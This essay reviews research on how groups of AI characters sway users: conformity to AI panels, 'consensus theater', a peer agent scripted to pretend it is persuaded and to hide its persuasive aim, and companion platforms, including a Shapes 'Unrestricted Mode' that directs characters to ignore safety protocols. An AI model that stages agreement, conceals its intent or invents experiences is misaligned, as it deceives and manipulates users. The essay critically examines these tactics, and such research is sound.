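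Before seeing any advice, participants were right about 64% of the time. On the income task, their final accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the median participant got 68% right with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

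How the panel split mattered more than its size. The next table shows how often participants who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Votes on the panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Each case had only two possible answers, so an adviser who broke with the majority always sided with any participant who also disagreed with it. The dissenter was like the single ally in Asch's experiments, and participants followed the majority less often when they had an ally. The difference between 5 to 0 and 4 to 1 was statistically clear for reoffending and dating but not for income, where participants relied on the advisers most, perhaps because few people in Japan would know much about American incomes in the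 1990s.

Participants who started with the right answer were less likely to keep it when a panel of three was unanimously wrong than when one member dissented from the wrong majority. For income, they kept it 21% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 60% of the time when there was a dissenter. The corresponding figures were 42% and 75% for reoffending, and 32% and 65% for dating.

A dissenter also made people less likely to accept good advice. On the income task, when the majority of a panel of three was right, participants who had started out wrong corrected their answer 90% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 46% of the time if it was divided. On the reoffending task, participants who initially disagreed with a panel of five ended up right in 67% of cases if it was unanimous and in 37% if one adviser dissented.

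Tsuchiya and Baba say that a lone dissenter relieves conformity pressure, but they did not choose which cases had a dissenter. That depended on whether the trees disagreed, and the trees were especially accurate when they all agreed. The cases with a dissenter were therefore probably harder, which would affect people's answers even if they ignored the vote. A cleaner experiment would keep the case and the arguments the same and change only one adviser's answer.

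Lee and Lee did assign disagreement at random, although their single dissenter opposed the participant. Participants rated the agents in these mixed groups as more trustworthy, fair-minded and useful than agents who all opposed them. This is not very surprising, because the rating was an average and two of the three agents in a mixed group agreed with the participant. Participants rated the dissenter only slightly lower than the other two agents, so they did not seem to resent it. In their comments, they said that precise dates and definitions had persuaded them, while vague or repeated disagreement seemed stubborn.

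Some experimental evidence therefore supports adding a dissenter to a cast to make users more cautious, but nobody has shown that it makes them more accurate overall. If Mara always argues against Ines and Tobias, she will protect Dana from their mistakes but also mislead her when they are right. It might be better for Mara to disagree only when she can point to something specific, such as a clause in the lease.

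### Pressure, evidence and pushback

The results of the three experiments seem to conflict on why people follow a group. Song and colleagues found that people felt more pressure in larger groups, and found no sign that they treated agreement as evidence. But Tsuchiya and Baba's participants rated pressure low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the ratings hardly varied between one adviser and five. They still followed unanimous panels much more often than divided ones, and some said they had treated the advice as a vote.

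The type of question probably explains part of this. Agreement can be evidence about someone's income, but it is much weaker evidence about whether society should welcome self-driving cars. Lee and Lee's contrast between facts and values, which they found with the same people and the same agents, also supports this explanation. But the type of question can't explain everything, because three agents had the larger effect on the topic of whether violent games make young people violent, which is partly a factual question.

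How the characters interact may also matter. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers each presented a judgment and did not talk to one another or react to the participant. Song and colleagues' agents introduced themselves, answered the participant and endorsed each other, which is much closer to a group chat and gives people more reason to feel left out.

In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave panels of three advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone. Participants in a separate check found these advisers more human-like, but accuracy and reliance did not change significantly on any task, and the pressure people felt did not rise on average. The human-like panel seemed more useful for judging dates and left people feeling more in control of their income judgments. Names and faces may matter more when the characters have a history with the user, which these advisers lacked.

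Song and colleagues and Tsuchiya and Baba both found the clearest benefit or effect with three voices, but probably for different reasons, so three may not be ideal in general. Song and colleagues' agents always agreed with one another, so only something like resistance from users, or chance, could explain why five agents had no more effect than three. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers could disagree, and larger panels disagree more often. Three independent advisers with 70% accuracy all agree on 37% of questions, but five all agree on only 17%. When the panel of five split 3 to 2, participants' accuracy did not improve, and their confidence fell on two of the three tasks.

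A majority vote of five independent advisers would be right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for three. People who read the advice one item at a time did not get that benefit, partly because the actual advisers' errors overlapped and partly because close votes were confusing. A program could count the votes for the user, but if the characters share a source, the count would seem more precise than it is.

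Whether users resist agreement among characters is the least certain part of this account. Some of Lee and Lee's participants found complete agreement suspicious. One wrote that it "looked coordinated or scripted" and asked why no agent had raised a counterpoint. Others in the same setup found agreement reassuring. Participants made these comments afterwards, and one describes agents that supported the participant's existing view, which the setup was not supposed to produce.

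Distrust does not reliably protect people from influence. Participants rated the three opposing agents as less trustworthy, even though these agents shifted their opinions most. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when 83 people used a single chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. Participants trusted a chatbot that always opposed them less than one that always agreed, but it shifted their opinions more. Users' reported trust in a cast is therefore a poor measure of its influence on them.

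Earlier studies of robots also had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews two robot versions of Asch's experiment, only one of which found significant conformity, and a study in which children conformed to robots while adults tended to resist. All of these groups were small, and the experiments differed in the task and in how much participants interacted with the robots. The newer experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now far out of date, so the effects may not be the same size with current systems.

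### Staged agreement

In Lee and Lee's third arrangement, the supporting agents changed sides because the program replaced their prompts, not because of anything said in the discussion. Participants could not see this, and some took the change as a sign that new reasons had emerged. One wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Others found the sudden reversals confusing and lost some of their trust.

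By the end of the factual discussion, users' confidence had risen by 28 points in the group where opposition spread among the agents, compared with 14 points in the group where one opponent remained alone. This was one of the few reliable differences in confidence. The first group did not move further from its initial answers, so apparent persuasion among agents may make users more certain without changing what most of them think. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* tests a related situation, in which the user watches one agent persuade another.

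*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, calls deliberate use of this effect "consensus theater". A company could have three characters recommend its product, or have a sceptical character gradually come round to it. The paper also describes a less deliberate version, in which one agent introduces a false source and others cite it until the claim seems well supported. Both are easy to build because adding another voice costs a developer almost nothing.

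The paper overstates its finding that unanimous opposition raised confidence quickly, because its figures count changes in confidence in either direction. When the full study counted rises and falls separately, unanimous opposition did not differ reliably from the other arrangements.

Lee and Lee propose several remedies, none of which they tested:

- The interface could show whether characters share a model, memory or sources, and point out when they are recycling the same evidence.
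- A program could stop characters from changing their position merely because others have, and require outside evidence first.
- When the characters converge quickly or the user's confidence jumps, the program could pause, ask the user for a reason, or delay showing that the characters agree.

If Dana could see that the characters share a source, she would know that their three answers are little more evidence than one. Labeling the characters as coming from different sources could mislead her, because models from different developers still make many of the same errors. Labels would also do little to reduce social pressure. Participants in Song and colleagues' study knew from the start that they were talking to AI agents, and some still felt like outsiders.

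The evidence for a pause is indirect and not very encouraging. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and confirm that they had read each explanation. They still changed most of the answers that differed from a unanimous panel's. The procedure may have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no comparison group without it. A pause after the characters have spoken, with time to look up the lease, might work better than one before. It would also make the chat slower and more tiresome, and Lee and Lee suggest saving the strongest interruptions for important decisions.

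Song and colleagues propose having some agents side with the user, or opening with a message that it is fine to disagree. They intend this partly to keep users from feeling pressured and partly to make persuasion more effective by avoiding resistance. Such an opening could therefore protect a user's independence or make a staged consensus harder to notice, depending on what the characters do next.

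### Groups that mix people and agents

In all of these experiments, one person faced a group made up entirely of AI. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, instead varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, a program repeatedly paired the members at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Partners each described it in a sentence, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group.

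| Share of agents | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.594 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725 |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, a larger number disrupted agreement, and a large majority restored it around the agents' kind of description. With 12.5% agents, the group settled on describing the figure as a recognisable creature, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with 75% it settled on lists of shapes such as triangles and squares. The agents all ran on the same model and described the figure in similar ways before they had interacted with anyone. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' descriptions more than the agents moved towards theirs.

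People in the 75% group agreed less with the final description than those in the 12.5% group, although both groups had converged strongly. They had a financial reason to match their partners and did so without much enthusiasm. This is another reason for developers not to treat a user's agreement in the chat as a sign of what the user thinks.

Chen and colleagues told the agents in a group, where they made up 33.3% of the members, to keep to their own wording. The group agreed less, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. When a smaller model that varied its wording more made up the same share of the group, similarity was 0.725 instead of 0.534. A character that consistently repeats itself may therefore shape how a user talks about a subject even if it wins few arguments.

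After the game, participants looked back at some of their exchanges, guessed which partners had been AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt each description. In most groups, they were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. In the 75% group, this pattern reversed. Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding an agent's identity removes a useful form of resistance. Their data cannot establish this, because participants may have guessed "AI" when they disliked a description, and no group saw labels showing which partners were AI.

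The pattern across the table is also less secure than its significance tests suggest. The study ran only one group for each share of agents, and descriptions within a group influence one another for 40 rounds, so an unusual start in one group could produce a dip or a peak. The study also used a single figure and asked nothing on which anyone already had an opinion. Even in the group with the most agents, six people could meet one another and reinforce a human way of describing the figure, whereas a user alone with a cast of characters has no other people to provide that support.

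## How watching one character persuade another moves a user

A character can also appear to be on the user's side. Suppose Dana would rather stay in her flat. Ines argues that Dana should move, while Tobias voices Dana's worries that moving would be expensive and the next landlord might be worse. Two rounds later, Tobias tells Ines that looking at a couple of flats wouldn't commit Dana to moving. Dana has now watched a character who seemed to share her doubts change his mind.

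This differs from the groups that Song and colleagues studied, in which several agents argued for one position and the participant faced them alone. Here only Ines argues, and Tobias is a peer, meaning that he seems to be in the user's position and Ines is trying to persuade him.

Adding persuaders can make users harder to persuade. Kadowaki, Fujiwara and colleagues compared one, two and three agents in an online shopping experiment, and found that two agents who agreed with each other persuaded customers best. Sasaki and Inaba, in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, cite related work in which extra persuaders made people feel alienated and less likely to be convinced. They put their second agent on the user's side partly to avoid this.

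### An experiment on eating habits

Sasaki and Inaba recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and assigned 120 to each of four conditions. Participants chatted by text with agents whose messages were written by GPT-4.1. One agent, the persuader, spent five turns encouraging the participant to eat regular meals, balanced meals or both, depending on which habits the participant had rated poorly. In three of the conditions, a second agent called Yuu answered the persuader before the participant did.

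Yuu began with doubts, asking in one conversation whether a convenience-store salad would do any good. In two conditions, the program changed Yuu's prompt at turn 3, and from then on Yuu agreed with the persuader. In another, Yuu kept objecting to the end. In that condition and one of the two where Yuu came to agree, Yuu had first chatted with the participant for five turns about exercise, sleep or cleaning. In one of these chats, Yuu admitted to letting things pile up on its desk.

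Participants rated their eating habits from 1 to 5 before the conversation and their intentions on a similar scale afterwards. The difference is the attitude change. Three gaps between conditions were statistically significant:

- 0.625 points between the befriended Yuu who gave in and the befriended Yuu who held out
- 0.425 points between the befriended Yuu who gave in and the unfamiliar Yuu who gave in
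- 0.358 points between the persuader alone and the befriended Yuu who held out

Subtracting these figures from one another shows how each condition compared with the persuader alone.

| Condition | Attitude change relative to the persuader alone | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Befriended Yuu who gave in | +0.267 | No |
| Unfamiliar Yuu who gave in | −0.158 | No |
| Befriended Yuu who held out | −0.358 | Yes |

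Adding a peer who gave in therefore did not clearly change users' attitudes more than a persuader working alone, and without the friendly chat the average was slightly lower. The befriended peer may have helped modestly, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. Sasaki and Inaba conclude that a persuaded peer promotes attitude change, but their results are clearer evidence that an unpersuaded peer hinders it.

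Conformity may not explain all of that. The version of Yuu that held out had instructions to argue against each of the persuader's messages, and some participants adopted its excuses. When Yuu suggested that it was fine to slack off on some days, one parent replied that they slacked off whenever they were tired. A peer who stayed undecided without arguing would make a fairer comparison.

### The effect of befriending the peer

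The friendly chat affected participants' attitudes more than their opinion of the persuader. They rated the persuader as more persuasive when Yuu gave in than when Yuu held out, by 0.367 points with the chat and 0.400 without it. Asking users how persuasive a character was could therefore miss the influence of a friendship with another character.

Sasaki and Inaba suggest that the chat built familiarity and trust. It may also have given the persuader material to use, because the persuader's prompt included the dialogue history. In one published conversation, the persuader opened by mentioning an interest in languages and cleaning, which had presumably come up in the chat with Yuu. Some of the 0.425 points could therefore come from the persuader being better informed.

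If friendship makes a peer more influential both when the peer is persuaded and when the peer resists, a stranger's objections would have held participants back less than a friend's did. The experiment cannot show whether this is true, because no group met an unfamiliar Yuu who remained unpersuaded.

### The jump at the third turn

After the conversation, participants reread their own messages and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion when they wrote each one. When participants talked with the persuader alone, acceptance rose gradually. In both conditions where Yuu gave in, acceptance rose sharply and significantly between turns 2 and 3, just as Yuu changed its mind (p < 0.0000001 in each). Acceptance did not rise significantly at that point when Yuu held out.

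Part of the jump made up for a lower start, since participants who heard Yuu's doubts had accepted less during the first two turns than those who talked to the persuader alone. The doubts make Yuu's later change of mind more believable, but they also give the user reasons to resist.

Another published conversation shows how hard it is to attribute a participant's change of mind to the peer. Yuu gave in at turn 3, but the participant objected that high prices made even cheese and tomatoes expensive, and rated their own acceptance at 1. The persuader then recommended cheaper foods such as eggs and warned that poor health leads to medical bills. Yuu liked the idea of eggs, and the participant's rating rose to 5. The participant's reply mentioned medical costs, which only the persuader had brought up, so the persuader's argument may have mattered more than Yuu's example.

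The procedure may also have revealed to participants what the experiment was about. Before chatting, they practised on ten short exchanges, judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion in each, and had to get at least seven right. They rated their own acceptance after seeing how the whole conversation ended.

Another weakness in the measure of attitude change is that the first and last surveys asked different questions. The first asked how often participants usually ate three meals a day, and the last asked how often they would like to. Someone who skipped breakfast but already wanted to eat it would show a change even if the conversation had no effect. When the topic covered both regular and balanced meals, Sasaki and Inaba used whichever answer had changed more. These choices probably inflated the scores in all four conditions, so the differences between conditions are more informative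 than the scores.

The study relied entirely on self-reported outcomes and didn't check what participants ate the following week. Healthy eating is also a harmless goal that many people already share. A peer might have less effect on someone who has good reasons to refuse, such as Dana if she can't afford to move.

### Earlier work with animated agents and robots

In *Is Two Better than One?*, Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when people only watch a conversation, whereas Sasaki and Inaba's participants took part. They compare this to a televised debate, in which the candidates argue with each other to win over the audience.

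Just over 200 people saw short clips of animated agents recommending invented films. For each genre, the clip promoted the film that the participant had rated lowest. Every clip contained six arguments, but the agents delivered them differently.

| Who gave the arguments | Average rise in the film's rating (five-point scale) | How persuaded viewers said they were (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, to the viewer | 0.285 | 2.88 |
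| Two agents, to the viewer | 0.413 | 3.03 |
| One agent, to another agent who seemed to be coming round | 0.604 | 2.97 |

In a study by Kantharaju and colleagues, viewers' ratings rose most when they watched one agent persuade another, although they felt most persuaded when two agents addressed them directly. The researchers call watching the most effective arrangement, but the differences in rating change were not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, people underestimate how much a conversation aimed at someone else influences them. Sasaki and Inaba cite a 2019 robot experiment by Kaneko, Iwasaki and Nakanishi, in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than it did with direct persuasion.

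The other character doesn't have to exist. *Leveraging the Presence of Other Robots to Promote Acceptability of Robot Persuasion* (Sakai, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in an Osaka shopping mall, where small robots took souvenir photographs and asked visitors to choose between two backgrounds. When the robot made no recommendation, 47.1% chose the image on the right, which served as the baseline. When it said that an imaginary robot friend had picked one of the images and wanted the visitor to do the same, 66.2% followed the friend's choice. With ten imaginary friends, 72.0% did, which was not significantly more than with one.

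These were real choices in 426 conversations, which makes them better evidence of behaviour than a survey. But visitors were only choosing the background of a photograph, so the stakes were low. The robot also passed on a request as well as an opinion, so some visitors may have agreed out of politeness. Visitors were less willing to recommend the robot when it had mentioned one friend than when it had mentioned none.

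Adults can resist robots in other settings. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated Asch's line test in Britain with groups of three small humanoid robots. Among 60 adults, wrong answers from human companions reduced accuracy, but wrong answers from robots had no significant effect. However, 43 children aged seven to nine did worse with the robots than alone, and when the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's errors matched the robots' answer. The study did not test children with human companions, and the children may have been deferring to the adult who ran the test.

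The task probably explains much of the difference between these adults and Sasaki and Inaba's. Adults can see which line is longer, so they learn nothing useful from a robot's answer. They may be less sure whether they could keep up regular meals, and the doubts of someone with the same problem seem relevant. Yuu also talked with participants, while Vollmer and colleagues' robots only announced answers. Culture may also matter, since Vollmer and colleagues note that people conform more on Asch's test in collectivist societies. The adults' resistance to robots is therefore little reason to expect users to resist a friendly peer in a chat.

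A study of robots gives some support for the effect of a peer who holds out. *Investigation of Effects of Discussion Development and Appearance on User's Understanding* describes 2,925 conversations at an exhibition. The results suggest that users became more confident in their opinion when a small humanoid robot shared that opinion and disagreed with an opposing robot. Lifelike androids did not have the same effect.

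### A peer who is scripted to give in

Tobias's change of mind is evidence for Dana only if it depends on the quality of Ines's argument. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that Ines has a good case. If Tobias gives in to 60% of good arguments and 20% of poor ones, his giving in should raise her estimate to 75%:

P(good case, if Tobias gives in) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

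If the program makes him give in at the third round whatever Ines says, both rates are 100%, and Dana's estimate should stay at 50%. A peer scripted never to give in is equally uninformative. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) suggests that two dissenting robots may make people hesitate, which could help someone avoid a scam or help a manipulator. A scripted objection would cause that hesitation whether or not the offer was a scam.

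Removing the script would only partly solve the problem. Hu and Qu found that repetition alone can sway small models, so an unscripted Tobias might be persuaded by a poor argument almost as easily as by a good one.

Besides setting the moment of agreement, Yuu's prompts told it to win the participant's favour through self-disclosure and empathy, and not to reveal during the friendly chat that persuasion would follow. Even when Yuu objected, its aim was to help the persuader "persuade more effectively". The interface displayed Yuu's messages on the participant's side of the screen and the persuader's on the other. Yuu also claimed experiences that a program can't have, telling one participant that it had recently got into canned mackerel.

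Some uses are easy to defend. Sasaki and Inaba propose a health companion that works towards a goal alongside the user, and a similar peer for online learning. Someone who has chosen to eat better may benefit from a peer who raises the usual objections, because the coach then answers questions that the user might be embarrassed to ask. Separate roles may also help learners. In *The pedagogical agent split-persona effect*, Baylor and Ebbers (2003) found that separate expert and motivator agents taught better than one agent combining both roles. A motivator can encourage a student, and a peer can raise common objections, without either pretending to be persuaded.

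The same method could sell a subscription, as in the "consensus theater" that Lee and Lee describe. A pair of characters could also combine the appeal of an expert with that of a peer, by having the expert make the case and the peer accept it. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* describes a study in which robots presented as peers persuaded people better than robots presented as authorities, whereas Kantharaju and colleagues' viewers found expert-looking agents more persuasive than student-like ones. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, the larger change in attitude followed five turns of small talk, while a companion character may have been talking with a user for months.

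Telling users that the peer is an AI would not be enough. Sasaki and Inaba's participants saw Yuu labelled as a "Dialogue Agent" with a robot icon. To judge what the peer's agreement is worth, a user would need to know the following before the friendly chat starts:

- The same operator controls both characters and wants the user to reach a particular decision.
- The peer will change its mind at a set point, whatever the arguments.
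- The peer's habits and experiences are invented.
- The persuader can read what the user tells the peer.

A notice for Dana could read, "Tobias will share your doubts at first and then agree with Ines. We wrote it that way." Sasaki and Inaba did not test such a notice, so it is unclear how much influence Yuu would still have if users saw one. A developer could find out by repeating the experiment and showing the notice to half of the participants. If the effect disappeared, it would have depended on users mistaking a script for a change of mind. Children may need more than a notice, and Vollmer and colleagues call for a discussion of whether children need protective measures such as regulation.

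## Companion and role-play platforms

Companion platforms offer characters for friendship, romance or role-play rather than for tasks. Users can talk to several characters in a group chat or through a single chatbot that plays them all. Character.AI's creation page is designed for one character per chatbot, but Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, found that many creators include a whole family or classroom. One model then writes all the parts, the arrangement that made characters most agreeable in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Other users have several companions that don't interact with one another. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found simultaneous relationships with different AI companions in 3.5% of cases.

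### Shapes

Shapes is an app that puts people and AI characters in the same group chats. Users create the characters, many of them based on celebrities or fiction. In an April 2026 press release, *AI Enters the Group Chat*, Shapes.inc reported more than 400,000 monthly users, over three million characters and $8 million in funding. It said most users were between 13 and 30.

Shapes says its characters decide whom to message and when, and can revive a chat that has gone quiet. They appear in the app just as human members do, which the company presents as an advantage over Discord and X, which label AI accounts as bots. The characters used to run on Discord, but in May 2025 Discord banned the company and more than 100,000 of its bots for breaking developer rules, according to GamingHQ's *Discord Bans 100,000+ AI Bots from Shapes.inc After Major Policy Violations* (2025). TechIssuesToday reported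 that Shapes complained of unfair targeting.

The founders present group chat as a remedy for "AI psychosis". Digital Today defines the term as delusions or a sense of persecution that develop after long private conversations with a chatbot. Shapes uses it more loosely to describe people who spend extreme amounts of time with AI and are manipulated, and calls its own app "the antidote". The press release cites no study of whether group chat prevents either problem. It also advertises that thousands of users spend two to four hours a day in the app, which seems similar to the extreme use it warns about.

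The company counted more than 13 million minutes of use in March 2026, or about 32 minutes per user. About 3,500 people using the app for two hours every day would add up to that total. Most users therefore probably use the app only briefly, while fewer than one in a hundred may be responsible for much of the activity. The antidote claim is about the heaviest users, and the average gives little information about how they are doing.

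Shapes also calls itself the only app where people can talk to AI with friends. Character.AI's group chat already allowed this in 2023.

Truth in Advertising's *Shapes, Inc* describes the consumer group's investigation of the app, which followed a reader's tip. The app's minimum age is 13, and a tester joined as a 15-year-old. When the tester created a character, the app offered an "Unrestricted Mode" that directs the character to ignore all safety protocols. The group also found public characters that would readily produce explicit content or talk about illegal activities, although the company promises thorough automated screening on its website. Shapes did not respond to the group's request for comment.

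Truth in Advertising looked at characters one at a time, so its findings don't show whether group chat is safer. But a shared chat could spread the problem, because an unrestricted character's messages would enter the context of every other character. OpenAI is more cautious with users of the same age. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ to Prevent Kids From Emotionally Bonding*, reports that a restricted mode switches on automatically for users who give their age as 13 to 17, and that OpenAI also looks for signs that other users are underage.

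### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters in May 2026, according to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026). It filed for bankruptcy that October. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months in intimate conversations with the platform's characters, and Garcia argued that the platform caused his death. Harrison Dupré's publication, Futurism, later found characters on the platform that romanticised suicide, including one that discouraged a tester from contacting a crisis line.

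Character.AI moved to exclude under-18s in late 2025. After the company's bankruptcy, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would continue and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

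Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) and concluded that platforms control whether a relationship can continue, while users bear the consequences when it changes or ends. A user whose characters are all on one platform could lose them all at once.

### What role-players look for

Many people use Character.AI to play out a story rather than to keep a steady companion. Kieserman and colleagues collected the descriptions of 5.8 million chatbots on the platform and analysed 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts by users.

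| Feature of the description | Popular chatbots | Random chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession | 18% | 9% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Character from existing fiction | 39% | 57% |

Violence, jealousy and unequal power were more common among the popular chatbots. Some descriptions read like the premise of a romance novel, with a mafia boss or a possessive prince. Others set up a group, such as a "happy awkward family that gets in weird situations", which had drawn more than 35 million interactions. On Reddit, some users said that role-play helped them write fiction or rehearse situations that had upset them in real life. Others described spending whole days on the platform and losing interest in everything else.

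Users disagreed about limits on romantic and sexual content. One complained that a character had proposed marriage after a single compliment, and another was distressed by a description of sexual coercion, but more complaints were about filters that interrupted romantic scenes. Kieserman and colleagues studied what creators wrote and what users reported, so their figures show what people want from characters rather than how the characters behave.

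### How safe single characters are

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) tested how characters behave on 16 popular platforms. The 5,000 questions came from an existing safety test and covered 16 kinds of harm, such as fraud and defamation. On each platform, 100 popular characters and 100 others answered 50 questions each, with a new chat for every question. A separate model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or higher as unsafe.

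On average, 65.1% of the platforms' answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Everyday chats would produce far fewer unsafe replies, because the researchers chose the most challenging questions in the test. They also asked characters each question twice in a row and rated the two answers together, which gave a character two chances to fail. The ordinary models had no persona to play, so the gap could come from the role-playing, the way platforms train their models, or weak filters.

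The rate ranged from just under 39% on LoveScape to 80% on Joyland. Differences between types of character were smaller, so a user's choice of platform may matter more than the choice of character. Characters written as the user's enemy were about 8 percentage points less safe than their platform's average, and friends were about 4 points safer. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters were about 13 points less safe, while humble, optimistic and diplomatic ones were about 10 points safer.

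Popular characters were less safe than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that platforms may hesitate to tighten safeguards if this makes their most popular characters less appealing. The platforms' age controls are also weak. Rijo cites an analysis of 4,346 companion apps, 60% of which had store ratings that made them accessible to minors.

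### Effects on mood and loneliness

Chatting with a character often makes people feel better for a while. In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults in Australia who already used role-play companions chose characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI. They chatted for about ten minutes a day for a week, then stopped for a week. They rated their mood three times a day and filled in a depression questionnaire at the start and at the end of each week.

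The researchers sorted participants into four groups by depression, loneliness and anxiety. Mood rose during the day's chat, and the rise was significant in three of the groups. Depression scores fell during the first week in the two groups that started with the most depressive symptoms. The study had no control group, so some of that fall could be people recovering from a bad week.

The study's main warning is that, in a group with mild distress, depression rose again after the chats stopped, but the evidence for this is very weak. The group had only ten people, and the paper reports Z = 1.05 with p = 0.040 for the rise. A Z of 1.05 normally corresponds to a p of about 0.29, which is not significant.

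The type of character seemed to matter. Mentor and supportive friend characters improved mood in all four groups. Among the most distressed participants, those with a romantic companion had the lowest average mood, and it fell slightly during chats, though this could be chance. In earlier interviews with 16 users, one described venting to a harsh character whose replies fuelled the user's anger. The user kept thinking about the character afterwards and became blunter with real people.

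Moderation software flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthiest group, compared with 6% to 12% in the others. Most flagged exchanges involved violence or harassment, often as part of a story. Deng and colleagues conclude that counting flagged messages is a poor way to find users at risk.

Controlled evidence on loneliness is more reassuring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chats had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 adults who used Character.AI, found lower well-being among those who used it mainly for companionship, but lonely people may be more likely to seek companions. Both findings could be true, because the trial's participants were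 assigned to chat, whereas the survey's participants had chosen their characters and could use them as much as they liked.

### Can a model play a villain?

Wei and colleagues object when a criminal character gives advice that would work outside the story, such as how to commit fraud. They say they do not aim to remove every unsafe conversation, because a fictional world of inoffensive characters would lack depth.

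Models also play villains badly, according to Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*. They gave leading models of 2025 scenes with 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had language models look for lines that did not fit the character. The score for each performance was:

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_m + 0.15 × T

Each inconsistency has a severity from 1 to 5. D is the sum of these severities, D_m is the highest, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with four turns and two inconsistencies, of severity 1 and 2, would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 3.9.

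| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Scores dropped most between flawed but good characters and egoists, so models struggled with selfishness as well as evil. They did worst on traits such as deceit and manipulation, and often replaced a villain's scheming with plain aggression. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages models from deceiving anyone. That is plausible, but the gap between paragons and villains is only 0.59 points, about the penalty for one extra minor inconsistency. Newer models may also do better.

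These results describe two separate failures, since villains on real platforms are less safe and villains in general are less convincing. A poisoner who threatens the hero in every line and then gives the user a working recipe for poison is both dull and dangerous. A poisoner who flatters the hero, lies about the wine and never names the substance would be better fiction and do less harm. A developer could therefore allow deceit between characters while blocking instructions that work in real life. The hard cases are those where a character deceives the user, because a manipulative lover in a story uses the same words as a manipulative companion outside one.

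### What several characters could add

All the tests above involved one character at a time. The effects described here are inferences from those tests and from the experiments on groups, none of which used companion characters that users had known for long.

Adding characters would change the risk even if they ignored one another. Suppose three characters answer one of Wei and colleagues' questions, and each gives an unsafe answer 65.1% of the time. If their answers are independent, at least one is unsafe in 96% of cases (1 − 0.349³), and at least one is safe in 72% (1 − 0.651³). If they always fail together, the figures are 65% and 35%, the same as for one character. The user of a mixed group would often see both a harmful answer and a harmless one. But the harmless one might not be an objection, because few of the safe answers in the study were refusals.

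Characters could also put social pressure on a user. Jealousy is already part of many popular personas, and a group chat can give a jealous character a rival. If one character, Ines, sulks whenever the user, Dana, thanks another character, Tobias, Dana may start to limit the attention she gives each of them or feel responsible for keeping the peace. The characters could also leave her out by sharing jokes or carrying on without her. Some of Song and colleagues' participants felt like outsiders after a short debate with agents they had just met. Being left out would probably bother someone more if they had come to the group for company.

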